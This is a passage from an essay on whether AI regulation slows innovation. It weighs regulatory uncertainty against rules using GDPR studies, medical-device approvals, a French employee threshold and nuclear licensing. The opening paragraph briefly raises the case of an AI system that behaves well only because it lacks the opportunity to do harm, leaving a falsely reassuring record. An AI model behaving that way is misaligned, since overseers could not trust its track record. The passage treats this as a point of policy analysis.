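The model fits decisions about where to use AI better than decisions about whether to train a stronger AI system. Five years of using AI in marketing without incident would be little evidence about the safety of a new system that could do things its predecessor couldn't. A system might also behave well only because it lacked the opportunity to do harm, in which case its record would be falsely reassuring.

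### Whether uncertainty does more harm than rules

In a Brookings commentary, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (2026), Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that companies suffer more from not knowing the rules than from the rules themselves. The theory behind this is simple. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a product that will bring in $160 million under lenient rules or $60 million under strict ones, and each is equally likely. If it invests now, it expects a profit of $10 million. If it waits until the government decides, it can invest only under lenient rules, and its expected profit is $30 million:

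0.5 × ($160 million − $100 million) = $30 million

So the company waits. A definite rule that guaranteed revenue of $110 million would also give it a profit of $10 million, but the company would invest at once because it would gain nothing by waiting.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a study in which the first medical device of a new type spent about a third longer in the American approval process than the devices that followed it. The gap shrank when regulators published objective guidance, which suggests that unclear requirements caused part of the delay, though new types may also be harder to assess.

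The GDPR tests the stronger claim, that uncertainty does more harm than rules. Between April 2016, when the EU passed the law, and May 2018, when it began to apply, companies had the text but didn't know how strictly regulators would enforce it. If uncertainty did most of the damage, investment should have fallen sharply in those two years. Jia and colleagues' main study of venture deals, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found considerably smaller effects before the law applied than afterwards.

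That result counts against the claim but doesn't refute it. Many investors may have ignored the law until it took effect, and doubts about enforcement continued after that. The fall in deals was largest in the first six months, which fits either uncertainty that gradually cleared or compliance costs that companies paid once. Uncertainty about a law can also last. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, reports that many companies still find the GDPR legally uncertain, and 72% said in 2025 that Germany was overdoing data protection. Bitkom represents companies that want looser rules, but its survey suggests that many were still unsure what the law meant after seven years of applying it.

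The French threshold is a clearer counterexample. Employers can easily tell whether they have 50 employees, yet the rule still discouraged innovation. Uncertainty does delay some investment, as it did with medical devices, but the evidence doesn't establish that it usually does more harm than the rules themselves.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Much of the GDPR's measured harm fell on small companies. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen cite a comparison across 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to the European market lost an average of 8% of their profits. Small technology firms lost more, while large providers of IT services had no significant decline. The few companies that build frontier models resemble the large providers, so the findings on app launches and venture deals are poor guides to how fast those companies would advance under regulation. The findings are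 more relevant to start-ups that build products on frontier models and to new laboratories looking for their first investors.

The German finding that compliance crowds out ambitious projects also applies less to frontier developers, because their paperwork costs little compared with their chips. A rule that used scarce computing power or researchers' time could matter more. Halving experimental compute is estimated to slow algorithmic research by 20% to 34%. On those estimates, a rule that diverted 5% of that compute to safety tests would slow the research by about 2% to 3%. Some of those tests might also help the company build a better model.

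The French result could carry over wherever an AI law has a sharp threshold. The leading developers are far above California's revenue threshold, but they could stop a training run just short of its compute threshold. Disclosure duties are probably too light to make that worthwhile. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would give developers a much stronger reason to stay just below the threshold.

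Rapid product cycles reduce the value of waiting for clearer rules. In the earlier example, suppose the company lost customers to a rival while it waited, so that its revenue under lenient rules fell from $160 million to $115 million. Waiting would then be worth only $7.5 million, and the company would invest immediately. Frontier developers are in much the same position, so uncertainty after the order against Anthropic may have delayed their research less than it would have in a slower industry. It could still affect investment in data centres, which take years to build and are hard to repurpose.

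Nuclear power is a poor guide to what a licence for releasing AI would do. Companies must build each reactor separately, and American regulators changed the requirements during construction. An AI developer trains a model in months and can then sell access to millions of people, so one approval would cover every copy. The developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one, whereas a reactor without a licence produces nothing. A law would be more likely to cause stagnation like that of nuclear power if it also restricted training and internal deployment, or if it delayed releases long enough to cut off the revenue that pays for chips.

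International competition affects the comparisons in both directions. The GDPR drove away foreign investors in particular, but the leading AI developers are American and can raise plenty of money at home. Investors who left because of strict American rules would find few comparable developers elsewhere. Jia and colleagues nevertheless warn that each country may gain by keeping its own data rules lax, even if all would be better off under a common strict standard. A slowdown can also be uneven across countries. Nuclear construction nearly stopped in the United States, but Eash-Gates and colleagues note that China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990.
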